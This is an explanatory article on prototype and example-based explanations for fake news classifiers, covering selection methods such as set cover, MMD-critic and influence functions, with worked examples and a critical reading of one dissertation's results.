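# Prototype-based explanations for fake news text classifiers, and whether they make decisions transparent

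## What is a prototype explanation of a fake news verdict?

A fake news classifier is a program that labels a news article, usually as "fake" or "true". Many of these classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of numerical settings adjusted during training. Nobody can read those settings as reasons for the label. A prototype explanation instead shows the reader a few example articles alongside the verdict. These articles are typical of that label, either for the classifier or in its training data.

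Suppose a reader submits an article headlined "Senator moved aid money offshore, insiders confirm". The classifier labels it "fake" and shows three articles from its training data that are also labeled "fake": one about a governor's secret bank account, one in which unnamed officials admit to rigging a tender, and one about a charity that kept its donations. The reader can see a resemblance (scandal, anonymous insiders, no documents) and may take it as the reason for the verdict, but the three articles contain no evidence about whether the senator moved any money.

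The nearest published case is a classifier that labels single sentences as propaganda, not articles as fake news. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence containing the words "overly aggressive or grandstanding", which it counts as propaganda by exaggeration. The system retrieves two training sentences to support this label. One attaches the word "Russian" to Paul Manafort, an American political consultant, and the other uses the phrase "witch hunt". The intended link is loaded language, but a reader could just as easily think it is the subject, since Manafort and "witch hunt" both recall the investigation into Russia and the Trump campaign.

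### How a text classifier reaches a verdict

Training starts from a collection of articles that already carry labels. The classifier has two parts. An encoder turns each text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers; the large versions of BERT and BART, two widely used language models, produce lists of 1,024. A final layer then turns the embedding into one score per label. If the numbers in the embedding are z₁ to zₙ, the score for "fake" is

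score(fake) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

where the weights w and the constant b are settings that training has fixed. The score for "true" has its own weights. A last step, the softmax function, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the larger number decides the verdict.

During training, the program compares these outputs with the labels and slightly adjusts the weights, usually in the encoder as well as the final layer, so that the right label scores higher next time. After many rounds, articles with the same label tend to have embeddings that lie close together. A computer can therefore look for "similar" articles by measuring the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers.

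No step in this procedure checks whether a claim is true. Verma (2026) points out in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* that doing so generally takes evidence from outside the text. A classifier that has only the text can use any feature that separates the training articles labelled fake from those labelled true. In the widely used ISOT corpus, the true articles all come from one newswire, so that feature can be the publisher's style. "Typical of fake news" therefore means typical of the articles that somebody labelled fake.

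In *Fake News Theories*, Cao, Metzger and Zafarani (2026) distinguish content-based detectors, which judge an article by what it contains, from propagation-based ones, which use the pattern of sharing on social networks. They also argue that an unexplained verdict is of limited use to journalists and fact-checkers, who need evidence to justify a decision. Prototypes can help a fact-checker see what prompted the verdict, but the fact-checker still has to find the evidence about the senator.

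### Prototypes, criticisms, neighbours and influential examples

Training articles can serve as explanations in several ways, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish. In their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) sort the methods by how the example relates to the model and to the item being examined.

A prototype is an article that represents a dataset or a class. If most fake articles in a corpus are political scandal stories, a few of those stories will serve as prototypes of the "fake" class. A criticism is an article that the chosen prototypes represent badly, such as a story about a fabricated cancer cure written in sober medical prose. Calling an article a criticism doesn't mean that the article or its label is faulty. Criticisms are meant to keep readers from concluding that all fake news looks like the prototypes. Both sets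 are chosen before the reader submits an article to the classifier.

Nearest neighbours, by contrast, are chosen separately for each article being classified. The program measures the distance from that article to every training article and returns the closest few. A neighbour may be an unusual article that doesn't represent any others. Poché and colleagues report that distances between raw inputs reflect the data more than the model, which is why many methods measure distances between embeddings instead.

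An influential example is a training article whose removal or up-weighting would noticeably change the trained model. The direct way to find one is to delete an article, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for each of 40,000 articles is impractical for a large network, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, the effect of giving one article slightly more weight. Poché and colleagues note that articles the model fits badly receive more influence, so outliers can dominate the ranking, and that the estimates rest on mathematical assumptions that generally don't hold for deep networks.

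An influential article may therefore be the opposite of a typical one. Yet *Interpretable Machine Learning in Natural Language Processing for Misinformation data* (Nkalashe, 2022), a master's dissertation that applies these methods to fake news, lists influential examples among four techniques for selecting prototypes. The three articles under the senator story would look the same on screen whether they were prototypes, neighbours or influential examples, so the reader needs to be told which they are.

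The more common way to explain a text classifier is word highlighting, in which a program estimates how much each word contributed to the verdict and colours the text accordingly. In the senator story, it might colour "insiders" and "confirm". Nkalashe tried both approaches and found that highlights, which explain one article at a time, made it hard to work out what a whole class has in common. A set of prototypes gives readers a sample of the class to study. Das and colleagues argue that highlights may be enough for judging whether a film review is positive, where anyone can see why a word counts, but are less adequate for judgements that people need training to make.

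Examples, unlike highlights, leave readers to guess which similarity the model responded to. In an illustration from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may think the colour makes them similar when the model has responded to the shape. This mistake is much easier to make with whole articles, which can resemble each other in topic, tone, length, layout or source. Nkalashe recommends using prototypes and highlights together, which seems right because the highlights narrow down which resemblance mattered to the classification.

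### Prototype theory and case-based reasoning

The term "prototype" comes from psychology. Rosch and Mervis (1975) describe the prototype of a category as its "clearest cases, best examples". A robin, for example, is a clearer case of a bird than a penguin is. Rosch adds in *Principles of Categorization* that prototypes have the attributes most representative of things inside the category and least representative of things outside it. Prototype explanations also draw on case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence dating from the early 1980s, in which a program retrieves a similar past case, reuses its solution, revises it if necessary and retains the result. Explanation by example usually uses only the retrieval step. Poché and colleagues recommend examples partly because people reason with them, but prototype theory supports this less than the shared name suggests. Rosch warned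 that the principles were not a model of how minds process categories, and she saw little evidence for claims that prototypes serve as one.

### Where prototypes come from

Some prototypes are chosen without a classifier. An algorithm picks a small set of the labelled articles that covers each class. Nkalashe counts this as an advantage, since a researcher can compare true and fake articles before training anything. But the prototypes would be the same whichever classifier the researcher trained afterwards, so they cannot on their own explain why a particular classifier called the senator story fake. They can still help test a classifier, and Poché and colleagues suggest running a trained model on them to find its weak points.

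Other prototypes are post-hoc explanations, produced after training for a model that was not built to give any. The algorithm that selects them uses the model's embeddings, or its outputs as well as the training data, so a different model would yield different prototypes. The verdict, however, does not depend on the prototypes. An ordinary distance also counts all the numbers in an embedding equally, whereas the final layer in the formula above gives some of them large weights and others almost none. Two articles can therefore be close together because of numbers that hardly affected the verdict.

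The last option is to build prototypes into the classifier itself. A prototype network, the design behind ProtoTEx, measures the distances between an article's embedding and a set of learned prototypes, then calculates the verdict from those distances, so it can't produce a verdict without the prototypes. In many designs, each prototype is a learned list of numbers that people can't interpret, so the system shows users the training articles nearest to it.

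In *Multimodal and Explainable Internet Meme Classification*, Thakur, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) built one system of each of the last two general kinds, though for harmful memes rather than news. Both systems started from the same pretrained encoders. One passed the features to an ordinary neural classifier and afterwards looked up similar training memes, which are strictly neighbours rather than prototypes. The other learned prototypes for each class and classified a new meme by comparing it with them. In detecting misogynous memes, the best version of the ordinary classifier reached an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.701, against 0.648 for the best prototype version. The examples displayed by the higher-scoring system had therefore played no part in its verdicts. Thakur and colleagues suggest that their prototype model scored lower because it relied entirely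 on fixed features, which other prototype networks need not do.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness concerns whether the examples played a part in the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and define plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. If the classifier called the senator story fake only because it lacked a newswire's opening line, three lurid scandal stories would still be a plausible explanation, but not a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will act on it.

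Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot settle whether it is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They are also cautious about models that are supposed to explain themselves. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each word, as a direct view of its reasoning, but later work cast doubt on that. Das and colleagues call their explanations "faithful by design" because their model calculates the verdict from the prototypes. On Jacovi and Goldberg's view, that claim still needs testing. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs.

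### What "transparent" can mean

In the most literal sense, a decision is transparent if someone can trace the computation from the article to the verdict through the examples shown. Prototypes chosen from the data alone don't make this possible, and post-hoc prototypes can only approximate it. A prototype network does better, because anyone with access to the model can list the distances and multiply them by the weights. But this covers only the steps after the encoder. Why the encoder placed the senator story near one prototype and far from another is as obscure as in any other neural network.

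Transparency can also mean simulatability, which is a reader's ability to predict the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test of this called forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation, but not the model, and guess its output. If all three prototypes in an explanation are labelled "fake", a participant can score well by copying the label without understanding the model. Asking for predictions on new articles without explanations is a better test.

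An editor or a moderator probably wants to know whether to trust a particular verdict, which is different from being able to trace or predict it. A classifier that labels every article with a newswire dateline "true" is easy to trace and predict, but its verdicts are worthless as soon as a forger adds a dateline. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the opposite case, a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the sensible-looking explanations and reject the silly ones, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. An experiment in which readers make better decisions with prototypes is therefore evidence that the prototypes are useful, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful.

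## How are prototypes selected from true and fake articles?

The ISOT corpus holds about 45,000 articles, and a reader will look at perhaps five of them. A selection method is a rule for choosing those five. Nkalashe applied four methods to fake news corpora: nearest neighbours, set cover, MMD-critic and influence functions. The first three compare articles by distance, so a researcher must first turn every article into a list of numbers. These can be simple text features, such as word frequencies, or embeddings from inside a classifier. Influence functions work from the classifier's training instead.

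### Nearest neighbours and clustering

For a nearest-neighbour search, the researcher chooses the distance measure and k, the number of training articles to return. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Cosine similarity compares only their direction, which helps with word counts because a long article has larger counts than a short one on the same subject.

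The search makes one comparison per training article, which takes a fraction of a second for a corpus the size of ISOT. Poché and colleagues warn that it becomes impractical for very large datasets unless the program uses a faster approximate method. They also describe two ways the results can mislead. The search returns the k closest articles even if the corpus contains nothing like the senator story. The classifier may also give a neighbour a different label from the article it is supposed to explain.

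Nkalashe built a set of articles for each class by finding the 20 training articles most similar to each test article, pooling the results and removing duplicates. The dissertation calls this clustering, but the method selects articles for their similarity to individual test articles, whether or not they resemble the rest of their class. A different batch of test articles would produce a different pool.

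Clustering in the usual sense divides the corpus into groups and takes one article from the middle of each. In k-medoids, the standard version for this purpose, the researcher fixes the number of prototypes, m, and the algorithm looks for the m articles that minimise

Σᵢ (distance from article i to its nearest prototype)

K-medoids starts with m articles as prototypes, assigns every other article to the nearest one, and keeps swapping prototypes for other articles as long as a swap lowers the total distance between articles and their prototypes. Different starting articles can lead to different results. K-means is less suitable because its centres are averages, which can't be read as articles. If k-medoids is run only on the fake articles, it doesn't take the true ones into account, so it may choose a "typical" fake article that has as many true articles near it as fake ones.

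### Greedy set cover

Set cover takes the other class into account. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, start by drawing a ball of radius ε around each candidate article and say that the candidate "covers" every article inside. They want the prototypes of a class to cover as many articles of that class as possible and as few of any other, and they want few prototypes. Together, these aims give a quantity to minimise:

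(articles left uncovered) + (times an article falls in a ball of the wrong class) + λ × (number of prototypes)

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large corpus. Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy algorithm, which adds one prototype at a time. At each step it scores every candidate by

gain = (newly covered articles of its class) − (covered articles of other classes) − λ

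and adds the candidate with the largest gain, stopping when no gain is positive. Suppose the ball around a scandal story contains 40 fake articles, 25 of which earlier prototypes already cover, and 6 true ones. Its gain is 15 − 6 − λ, or just under 9 when λ is tiny. Bien and Tibshirani also tried solving a relaxed version of the problem and rounding the answer, which comes with a mathematical guarantee but was slower and used more memory. They found the greedy results about as good, and the greedy order is useful in itself because a display with room for three articles can show the first three.

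They usually set λ to 1 divided by the number of articles, so that it only breaks ties. The radius ε matters much more. If it is so small that each ball contains only its own centre, every article becomes a prototype. If it is so large that each ball contains the whole corpus, a fake article also covers all the true ones, and the gain shrinks to the difference in size between the classes. Bien and Tibshirani choose ε by cross-validation, classifying held-out items by their nearest prototype and keeping the radius that gives the fewest errors. This is sensible for building a classifier, but the resulting set of prototypes may not be the one readers find most informative.

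The set cover algorithm determines how many prototypes each class gets, and more varied classes get more. In Bien and Tibshirani's main test, on 7,291 images of handwritten digits, it chose many more zeros than ones because people write zeros in more ways. Likewise, if the fake articles were more varied than the true ones, they would get more prototypes. The algorithm also leaves some articles uncovered because covering them would mean covering too many articles of the other class. Fake stories written like newswire reports are likely to be among them, so a set cover display tends to omit the fakes that are hardest to recognise.

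### MMD-critic

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, look for prototypes that are spread across the data in the same way as the whole corpus, and then for criticisms in the places where the match is poor. Their method, MMD-critic, measures the mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It replaces distance with a kernel, k, a function that gives two identical articles a similarity of 1 and two very distant ones a similarity close to 0. For n articles x₁ to xₙ and m prototypes p₁ to pₘ, the squared discrepancy is

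MMD² = (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(pᵢ, pⱼ) − (2/(mn)) Σᵢⱼ k(pᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term of MMD² is the average similarity among the prototypes, so it penalises sets of similar prototypes. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many articles. The last term does not depend on which prototypes are chosen. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the article that gives the lowest MMD², until it has m prototypes.

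It then looks for criticisms using the witness function,

witness(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, pⱼ)

which subtracts an article's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to the corpus. A large positive value means that the prototypes under-represent that region, and a large negative value means that they over-represent it. The algorithm selects articles with large values of either sign. It also adds a term, the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity table, which keeps them different from one another. For two criticisms with similarity s, this term is log(1 − s²), or about −0.01 when s is 0.1 and −1.66 when s is 0.9, so near-duplicates pay a heavy penalty.

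#### A worked example

In this example, four articles have embeddings that are single numbers, 0, 1, 2.5 and 8. The kernel k = exp(−d²/2) gives the similarity between two articles, where d is the distance between them. The similarities are as follows, with values below 0.001 shown as 0.

| Article | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.044 | 0 | 1.650 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.325 | 0 | 1.931 |
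| 2.5 | 0.044 | 0.325 | 1 | 0 | 1.369 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |

The sums add up to 5.950, so the last term of MMD² is 5.950/16 = 0.372. With a single prototype, the first term is 1 and the middle term is 2/4 times that article's sum. The results are:

- article 0: 1 − 0.825 + 0.372 = 0.547
- article 1: 1 − 0.966 + 0.372 = 0.406
- article 2.5: 1 − 0.684 + 0.372 = 0.688
- article 8: 1 − 0.500 + 0.372 = 0.872

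Article 1 gives the lowest value and becomes the first prototype. For the second, the algorithm tries each remaining article alongside it. The first term is now (2 + 2k)/4, where k is the similarity between the two prototypes, and the middle term is 2/8 times their combined sums:

- 1 and 0: 0.803 − 0.895 + 0.372 = 0.280
- 1 and 2.5: 0.662 − 0.825 + 0.372 = 0.209
- 1 and 8: 0.500 − 0.733 + 0.372 = 0.139

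Article 8 wins. The witness function then decides between the two articles left over:

- article 0: 1.650/4 − 0.607/2 = 0.11
- article 2.5: 1.369/4 − 0.325/2 = 0.18

The criticism is therefore article 2.5. (With only one criticism the determinant is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the diversity term has no effect.)

Article 8 resembles nothing else in the corpus, but it became a prototype because the first prototype already covered the other three articles fairly well and left article 8 unrepresented. Article 8 is now over-represented, since it makes up half of the prototypes but only a quarter of the articles, and the witness value there is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The criticism comes from the main group, so a reader who took "prototype" to mean typical and "criticism" to mean odd would misread both articles. In a fake news corpus, article 8 might be a recipe that somebody mislabelled as fake.

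The pair 0 and 2.5 would have been as good a choice as 1 and the outlier 8, since both pairs have exactly the same MMD², but the greedy algorithm could not select it after fixing article 1 as its first prototype. The selection also depends on the width of the kernel. With the wider kernel exp(−d²/50), the algorithm picks 2.5 and then 1 as prototypes and 0 as the criticism, so article 8 is no longer shown. If the researcher uses the prototypes as a classifier, cross-validation can set the width. No such test is available for a display meant only to describe the corpus, so it helps to run the selection at several widths and see which articles are still chosen.

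In one of the reviews published alongside the NIPS 2016 paper, an anonymous reviewer objected that the criticism step looks like outlier detection and that Kim and colleagues did not compare it with existing outlier detection methods. The example suggests that the two can give different results, at least when there are enough prototypes for an outlier to be selected as one.

#### Guarantees, labels and weights

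According to Jitkrittum's (2017) slides about the MMD-critic paper, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the kernel meets certain conditions. One condition is that no two different articles have a similarity above 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3), where n is the number of articles. For four articles the limit is 1/85, which articles 0 and 1 exceed with a similarity of 0.607. For 45,000 articles it is about one in 90 trillion. A researcher can meet this condition by making the kernel extremely narrow, but then every article is similar only to itself and all sets of the same size score almost equally. DEEL-AI, which develops the explanation software Xplique, states in its documentation that the Gaussian kernel, the type used in the example, meets the requirement, but under Jitkrittum's condition this depends on the kernel's width. The conditions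 are sufficient but not necessary, so greedy search may still work well in practice, as it did with the four articles, but the guarantee is of little help for a real corpus.

Kim and colleagues use the kernel in two forms. The global form ignores labels and summarises the whole corpus. The local form sets the similarity between articles with different labels to zero, so that an article can represent only its own class. Both forms require the similarity of every pair of articles, just as set cover requires every distance. For 45,000 articles that is about a billion pairs, and the full table takes about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

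A later method, ProtoDash, gives each prototype a weight. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) explains that unequal weights remove the extra conditions on the kernel but give a weaker guarantee. In the example, the weights that minimise the discrepancy would be about 0.48 for article 1 and 0.25 for article 8, so a reader could at least see that the second prototype stands for fewer articles.

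### Describing the corpus or the classifier

Set cover and MMD-critic accept any list of numbers and any set of labels, so what the prototypes describe depends on which ones the researcher uses. If the researcher uses word counts and the corpus's own labels, the prototypes describe the corpus and would be the same for any classifier. They can show, for example, that the fake articles are mostly about American politics, but not that a given classifier learned this.

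Researchers can involve the classifier by replacing the word counts with the numbers in one of its hidden layers, the stages between the input text and the final scores. Poché and colleagues trace the idea of measuring distance in the last hidden layer to Caruana and co-workers. DEEL-AI's version of MMD-critic has a setting for the layer in which to compare items, and the set cover tool from the software company Seldon accepts a preprocessing function that can compute the hidden-layer numbers.

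The researcher can also group articles by the classifier's predicted labels instead of the corpus labels. Suppose a fabricated story about a cancer cure is labelled "fake" in the corpus, but the classifier predicts "true". The story could become a prototype of fake news under the corpus labels, but the predicted labels put it in the "true" group. It may then be selected as a prototype or criticism of that group, and a fact-checker could notice the mistake. The switch changes very little on the training articles, because an accurate classifier reproduces almost all their labels. It matters more on articles the classifier has not seen, particularly those from new publishers, because it makes more errors on them.

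Using a hidden layer doesn't guarantee that the selection reflects the classifier well. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) applied three tests to a range of similarity measures. The model randomisation test replaces a trained network's settings with random ones and checks whether the measure still ranks the same examples as similar. If it does, the ranking never depended on what the network had learned. The other two tests assess plausibility by checking whether the retrieved examples belong to the same class or subclass as the item they explain. Some measures failed, and the cosine similarity of gradients did best. A gradient here is the list of adjustments that training on an article would make to the network's settings, so this measure treats two articles as similar when they would adjust the settings in the same direction. According to the paper, the tests cover only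 limited aspects of faithfulness.

Another option is to compare articles by how much each number contributes to the verdict. Measuring the distance between their lists of products wᵢzᵢ, from the scoring formula in the previous section, ignores numbers whose weights are close to zero. Poché and colleagues describe a related method by Kenny and Keane, which retrieves neighbours by comparing contribution scores, but doubt that such scores reliably capture a network's inner workings.

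Even the best of these choices doesn't show why the classifier reached its verdict, because readers still have to guess which similarity it responded to. If the prototypes of "true" are five newswire reports on trade talks, someone would have to change one feature, such as the dateline, and rerun the classifier to find out whether that feature mattered.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of training articles on the finished classifier. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique from statistics into machine learning.

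The calculation uses the loss, L, a number that measures how badly the model's output for an article fits the label. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss changes as each of the model's settings increases. The Hessian, H, is a table that records how the gradient itself changes, averaged over all the training articles. It measures how sharply the total loss curves around the trained settings. If a training article a receives slightly more weight, the settings shift at the rate

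I(a) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(a)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. The minus sign is there because training moves the settings in whichever direction lowers the loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other articles, which resist the change: where the curve is steep, moving a setting would raise their losses quickly, so it moves only a little. Removing an article from a corpus of n is the same as lowering its weight by 1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is −I(a)/n.

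This formula measures how far an article moved the classifier overall. It gives one number for every setting in the model, so a researcher must reduce the list to a single number, such as its overall size, to rank the articles. Nkalashe's dissertation used this formula with a convolutional neural network, a type of text classifier that scans for short word patterns, and kept the 100 most influential articles. The word highlights accompanying them came from a different kind of network, an LSTM, so the two explanations describe different models.

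An article can move the settings a long way without affecting the senator story at all. To explain one verdict, Koh and Liang measure the effect on the loss of one test article, t:

I(a, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(a)

The result is a single number. If it is negative, giving the training article more weight would lower the test loss, so the article supports the model's answer. For example, if a model has one parameter, the training article has a gradient of 2, the Hessian is 4 and the test article has a gradient of 3, the influence is −3 × ¼ × 2 = −1.5. In a corpus of 1,000 articles, removing this training article would raise the test loss by about 0.0015. Each test article has its own ranking of training articles, and an article that supports one verdict may count against another. The examples are therefore local explanations, like neighbours, and no longer describe the class as a whole.

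The loss of a test article depends on its label, but nobody knows the correct label of a newly submitted story. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses the label that the model predicted. It also reverses the sign of the score, so a positive score means that removing the training example should make the model less confident in its prediction. Using the predicted label is the right choice for explaining a classifier, since the aim is to find out why it gave its answer, even when that answer is wrong.

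Koh and Liang use logistic regression, a simple model with one layer of weights, to show how influence differs from similarity. Without the Hessian and the factor for how badly the model fits each training item, the influence formula measures only the similarity between a training input and the test input, much like a nearest-neighbour search. Including both changes the ranking of training items. When the model was trained to tell handwritten sevens from ones, some training images of sevens made it less sure that a test image was a seven, whereas a nearest-neighbour search based on pixels would count every seven as support.

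For a large network, the Hessian is too big to calculate in full. With 100 million parameters, it would have 10¹⁶ entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by estimating the product of H⁻¹ and the test article's gradient directly and reusing that result for every training article. The method is still slow. Han and colleagues trained only the last four of BERT's twelve layers and cut their training sets to 10,000 examples, but scoring those examples for one test input still took about ten minutes on a graphics processor. That is acceptable for auditing a few disputed verdicts, but far too slow for showing examples to every reader.

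### How reliable influence estimates are in deep networks

The formula is exact only for small changes in weight, and only if the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither of the last two conditions. Their Hessians often have no inverse, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes, so researchers add a damping term that makes the inversion possible. They are then calculating influence in a slightly different model, and only experiments can show whether it matches influence in the original model.

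The basic test of an influence estimate is to remove training items, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the estimated one. Koh and Liang found a close match for logistic regression on handwritten digits. Han and colleagues tested BERT on classifying sentiment in film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each test input, they removed the 10% of training examples with the highest positive influence and retrained. The model's confidence in its original answer fell by 6.0 percentage points on the sentiment task, compared with 1.7 after removing a random 10%. On the sentence task, it fell by 11.6 points, while random removal made almost no difference. Removing the examples with the most negative influence, which should have raised confidence, had no clear effect on the sentiment task.

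These results are encouraging for text classifiers, but the test removed 1,000 examples at a time. An explanation shows only three or four, and the ranking could be right about the top thousand on average but wrong about the top three. Removing a large group also takes the method outside the range where the formula is accurate. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out that estimates for groups can be inaccurate because removing many examples can change the model's settings a lot. They propose a correction that made the estimates more accurate in linear models.

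Tests on image classifiers were less favourable. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also varied with the training settings and the test image. The cause of the errors is still disputed. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined those experiments and the procedures for validating influence estimates, since a poor match between an estimate and the result of retraining can come from the retraining as well as from the formula.

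Retraining is a noisy standard because training starts from random settings and takes the articles in random order, so the same corpus can produce different classifiers. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore try to predict how removing data changes the whole spread of outputs across training runs. They found training examples that drastically altered the spread without necessarily changing the average. They also used this framework to derive influence functions without assuming that the training loss has a single lowest point, which helps to explain why the estimates sometimes work where the original theory's assumptions fail. Because training runs vary, an article might be highly influential for the senator story in one run and unimportant in the next, with both estimates correct.

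More recent work tries either to state the uncertainty or to remove it. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) replaces each score with a range that holds for all training data within a set distance of the actual corpus, but reports that a simple extension to deep networks fails. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which studies how models acquire capabilities, uses a method called MAGIC that calculates influence exactly by working back through every step of one training run, with the starting settings and data order held fixed. The method is valid only for training recipes that are smooth, meaning that small changes in the data's weights produce small, regular changes in the result. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests whether influence functions in language models recover the properties they should.

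There is also evidence that influence captures more than surface resemblance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* cites work by Adam and co-workers in which influence distinguished examples that relied on different internal circuits in a network trained on two kinds of modular arithmetic. If this also held for news classifiers, influential articles could help separate verdicts based on a dateline from those based on content, which distance alone can't do. However, the exact methods require a record of the training run, and even the approximate ones require the training articles and the classifier's settings. A newsroom that uses a detector through another company's website doesn't have access to any of these.

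## What do the selected articles show, and how are they displayed?

Few researchers have run these selection methods on fake news. Nkalashe ran all four on three collections of articles, tested how well a classifier could learn from each selection, and then tried several ways to make the selected articles readable. The first collection was the ISOT corpus, with 23,481 fake and 21,417 true articles. The second was *Covid-19 Fake News Infodemic Research Dataset (CoVID19-FNIR Dataset)* (Saenz, Kalathur Gopal and Shukla, 2021), a set of online posts about COVID-19 from February to June 2020. The third was South African, with 763 fake articles from disinformation websites and more than 40,000 true ones from news outlets. Nkalashe discarded most of the true South African articles to balance the classes.

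The selection methods worked on cleaned text, without digits, punctuation or common words such as "the". The removed elements therefore cannot explain why a method picked an article, even if a reader notices them in the original.

### What the four methods selected

The table gives the number of true and fake articles in each set. "Clustering" is the pooled nearest-neighbour search described in the previous section.

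| Method | ISOT (true / fake) | COVID (true / fake) | South African (true / fake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 29 / 43 | 24 / 33 | 20 / 32 |
| Set cover | 230 / 225 | 174 / 171 | 123 / 119 |
| Influence functions | 47 / 53 | 44 / 56 | 47 / 53 |
| MMD-critic | 54 / 113 | 49 / 92 | 42 / 87 |

The clustering sets are oddly small. The search selects 20 neighbours per test article, so the 20 true South African articles could all be neighbours of a single test article, if the search ran within each class as the methods chapter describes. They could also be the shared neighbours of many test articles, which would mean that a few articles are close to everything. Nkalashe doesn't report the number of test articles.

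The evidence on whether fake news is more varied than true news is mixed. Nkalashe takes the larger sets of fake articles from clustering and MMD-critic as a sign that it is. But set cover, which also gives more prototypes to the more varied class, chose slightly more true articles than fake ones in all three collections. The size of an MMD-critic set also depends on a number or an error threshold that the researcher supplies, and the dissertation doesn't give the values used.

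MMD-critic also produced ten criticisms, 90% of them fake. Nkalashe concludes from this that models are more likely to mistake fake news for true than the reverse. That doesn't follow, because the criticisms were chosen without using a classifier. Counting the classifier's errors in each class would have shown directly which mistake is more common.

The four methods often chose different articles:

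| Pair of methods | ISOT | COVID | South African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering and set cover | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Clustering and influence functions | 21% | 33% | 41% |
| Clustering and MMD-critic | 19% | 22% | 51% |
| Set cover and influence functions | 41% | 44% | 49% |
| Set cover and MMD-critic | 31% | 29% | 33% |
| Influence functions and MMD-critic | 51% | 56% | 52% |

The dissertation doesn't define these percentages, but the set sizes limit what they can mean. Clustering chose 72 ISOT articles and set cover chose 455. Even if all 72 were in both sets, they would make up only 16% of the larger one, so the 43% overlap must be a share of the smaller set, or about 31 articles. On the same reading, 51 of the 100 most influential ISOT articles were also MMD-critic prototypes. Two random selections of those sizes from the whole corpus would share less than one article on average, so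 the overlap is far larger than chance would predict, unless the methods ran on a much smaller sample. This is puzzling because influence functions tend to favour articles that a model fits badly, while MMD-critic selects articles that cover the data. Still, a reader shown three of the influential articles would typically see one or two that MMD-critic had left out.

### Training a classifier on each set

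To rank the sets by quality, Nkalashe measured the accuracy of an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word:

| Collection | Clustering | Set cover | Influence functions | MMD-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 36% | 41% | 67% | 71% |
| COVID | 33% | 39% | 56% | 59% |
| South African | 31% | 34% | 47% | 53% |

The dissertation describes this test in two incompatible ways. In the methods chapter, the test measures the accuracy of an already trained LSTM on articles outside the prototype set. In the results chapter, Nkalashe trains an LSTM on the prototypes alone and then tests it on unseen articles. The figures fit the second description. An LSTM trained on the ISOT corpus in the ordinary way scored 96%, and setting aside a few hundred prototypes could hardly have lowered that to 36%.

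If so, each network learned from 52 to 455 articles. Nkalashe expects larger sets to raise the accuracy, but set cover had by far the largest sets and came third every time.

Several of the scores are worse than guessing. Labelling every ISOT article "fake" would be right 52% of the time, and labelling every one "true" would be right 48% of the time, but the network trained on the clustering set scored only 36% on ISOT. Unless the test articles had a very different balance of classes, the network must have learned to tell the classes apart to some extent but applied the labels the wrong way round. Reversing all its answers would have given 64% on ISOT, 67% on COVID and 69% on the South African articles, and the last two figures are higher than MMD-critic's. One possible cause is a mix-up of labels, since the COVID collection originally used 0 for fake and 1 for true, the opposite of ISOT,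 and Nkalashe had to swap them. But that would not explain the low ISOT scores.

MMD-critic's 53% on the South African articles is also weak. With balanced classes and a test set of 300 articles, random guessing would score at least 53% about one time in six. If the test set had kept the original proportions of true and fake articles, always answering "true" would have scored 98%.

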